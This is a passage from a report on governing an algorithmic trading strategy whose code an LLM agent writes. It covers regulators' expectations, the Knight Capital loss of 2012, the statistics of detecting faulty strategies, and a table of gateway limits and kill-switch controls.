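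Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. According to the law firm Linklaters, ESMA also wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, and wants supervisors to look at AI in the yearly self-assessment. The firm can explain AI's role in the reversal strategy briefly, because no LLM takes part in live decisions. Compliance staff will find it harder to understand the program itself if the developer can't explain it to them.

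### What the FCA found and what regulators added in 2026

All ten firms in the FCA's 2025 review had adequate pre-trade controls, and most had a clear definition of a material change. Firms generally released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff watched closely. Self-assessments had improved since the previous review in 2018.

In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA reported that some firms had outdated policies or unclear procedures for testing and releasing algorithms, and that some gave their boards no information about releases. At some firms, nobody had recorded who was responsible for the pre-trade controls, or compliance staff knew too little to challenge the traders. The FCA asked two of the firms for attestations, which are formal statements that they would make the required improvements.

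The review found that some firms using other companies' algorithms did not understand well how those algorithms had been developed, and relied on the vendor to test them in simulation. A bank whose LLM agent writes and tests its trading code can end up understanding that code just as poorly. The review covered only ten firms, which were not chosen for being banks, so it cannot show how common these weaknesses are at banks.

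In 2026, regulators mainly explained how existing rules apply to AI. The FCA has long said that it will not introduce AI-specific regulation. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) reports that the FCA's guidance of 19 October covers the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The last two matter for a trading desk. The guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), draws its examples of good and poor practice from supervision, contact with industry and the FCA's own AI testing programmes. On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for companies that develop and deploy agentic products in financial services.

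### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty software release. The fullest account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, took customers' orders, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

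In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The developers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting in each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg so that the flag would activate only the new code. From 27 July a technician copied the new code in stages to the router's eight servers but missed one. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

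At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the other seven servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

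In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It was left with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and short sales of about $3.15 billion. Knight later paid $12 million to settle SEC charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The new code worked, so validating it would not have prevented the loss. The SEC found that a simple second check of the release could have revealed the missed server. A procedure for reading the emails could also have revealed it, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Each of these steps would have interrupted this chain of events but would not have prevented a similar loss from another cause.

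An automatic limit between the router and the exchanges would have stopped the orders, whatever the cause and whoever wrote the code. Knight already had a $2 million position limit on the account that received the unmatched trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit would have acted almost at once. Knight instead relied on people watching a screen that showed positions but not limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

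Knight had earlier warnings. In October 2011 one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on leftover test data. Knight fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. In its reviews under the market access rule, Knight mostly checked that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the router failed.

A coding agent could cause a similar accident by reusing an old setting without knowing its history. Because the agent can write a repair in minutes, staff might also be tempted to patch a program while it is still trading. Knight's experience suggests that they should stop the program first, then look for the fault.

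### Why returns are too slow a warning

A bank might expect to notice a faulty strategy from its losses. Suppose it wants to tell a true Sharpe ratio of 1.4 from zero. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing a worthless strategy, and wants an 80% chance of recognizing a good one. These choices correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a Sharpe ratio measured over T years is about 1/√T. The time needed is therefore:

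T = [(1.645 + 0.842) / 1.4]² ≈ 3.2 years

This is longer than the two years it takes for a true ratio of 1.4 to be two standard deviations above zero, because after two years the measured ratio would still fall below that threshold about half the time. For the approved strategy's ratio of 0.9, the required time is 7.6 years.

Even the deleted minus sign would take a long time to detect. Ignoring trading costs, deleting it turns a true ratio of 1.4 into −1.4. The gap is twice as large, so the bank needs a quarter of the time, about nine and a half months. With $1 million and volatility of 10% a year, the reversed program would lose about $2,700 in an average week, while ordinary weekly swings have a standard deviation of about $13,900. Traders could easily dismiss several losing weeks as bad luck.

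Other signals are much faster:

- **Order rates.** The program should send about 120 orders a day and never more than one per stock, apart from replacements. A loop like Knight's would exceed that within a second.
- **Differences from a reference version.** The bank runs the last validated version on a separate computer with the same live prices, and compares the two sets of target positions before any orders go out. A deleted minus sign produces a difference of about 200% on the first day. The comparison will miss faults that both versions share, and bad prices that reach both, so the reference should use a second data source if possible.
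- **Trading costs.** The bank compares each trade's price with the midpoint of the market when the program decided to trade. Suppose costs double from 0.05% to 0.10% per trade, and individual results vary by about 0.5%. With the same error rates as before, the bank needs about 620 trades to notice, or roughly five days. Trades on the same day can be unlucky together, which would make it somewhat longer.

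At the rate this strategy trades, the doubled cost would take another 4.2% a year from its return and cut its Sharpe ratio from 0.9 to about 0.5. Detecting that drop from returns alone would take about 36 years.

These signals don't show whether the strategy's financial idea has stopped working. The main evidence for that is returns and repeated liquidity tests, and the bank can only limit its losses while it waits for that evidence.

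### Limits for the reversal strategy

The following limits suit the $1 million approval. The bank's gateway, a separate program between the strategy and the exchange, enforces the limits on orders. The amounts are judgments, and the validator should adjust them after the first weeks of trading.

| Control | Limit | Reason | When the program reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total positions | $1 million, counting purchases and short sales | The approval | Gateway rejects orders that add to positions |
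| Position in one stock | $25,000 | Five times the average | Same |
| Single order | $50,000 | Enough to turn a full purchase into a full short sale | Gateway rejects the order |
| Price | Within 2% of the midpoint | Large stocks rarely trade further away | Gateway rejects the order |
| Purchases minus short sales | $50,000 either way | The two should balance | Gateway rejects orders that widen the gap |
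| Orders per day | 400 | About three times the usual number | Program stops |
| Value traded per day | $1 million | About three times the usual $320,000 | Program stops |
| Difference from reference | 1% without an approved explanation | Should be zero | No orders that day |
| Average cost over 600 trades | 0.10% | Twice the assumed cost | Limit on positions halves, pending review |
| Loss in one day | $25,000 | Four standard deviations | Program stops |
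| Total loss | $100,000 | One year's standard deviation | Approval lapses |

A faulty patch that reversed every position in a full portfolio would have to trade up to $2 million, so the daily limit would stop it about halfway even if the comparison with the reference had missed the fault. During a staged release with $100,000, the bank should reduce the dollar limits in proportion. Otherwise they would be too high to stop a faulty version trading that smaller amount.

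The limit on total loss will sometimes stop a good strategy. If returns follow a normal distribution, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.9 has about a 10% chance of reaching the limit within a year, compared with about 32% for a worthless one. Reaching the limit is therefore a reason to investigate the strategy, but it doesn't prove that the strategy has failed.

When the program stops, the kill function cancels its open orders but leaves its positions open. The gateway should still accept orders that reduce those positions, and a named person outside the desk should decide whether to close them. At least two people need access to the kill function, and the bank should test it regularly. The coding agent should have no access to the kill function or the gateway.

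These responses follow Principle 5 of SS1/23, in which the PRA expects firms to consider restricting a model when tests show that a significant breach of performance has happened or is likely. Rising trading costs are therefore enough to justify a smaller limit before any loss occurs. For material models, firms should also set a maximum tolerance for poor performance and respond with closer monitoring, an alternative model or redevelopment once results pass it. A $1 million strategy may not be material, but the same approach takes little effort here because the gateway enforces most of the controls.

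The PRA also covers manual adjustments to a model's output, such as when a trader who distrusts the program halves its positions every Friday. The bank should record the reason for the adjustment and decide when it will end. If it continues, the bank should ask whether the model's design is at fault. The desk might then ask the agent to build the Friday rule into the code, which would be a material patch.

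The approval might expire after six months. By then the validator could use about 15,000 live orders to check that the program follows its specification and that its costs are as expected. But a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a margin of error of about ±2.8, so live returns would give the bank almost no help in deciding whether to raise the limit to $10 million. That decision would still depend on the tests of the liquidity explanation and on data that the agent never searched.
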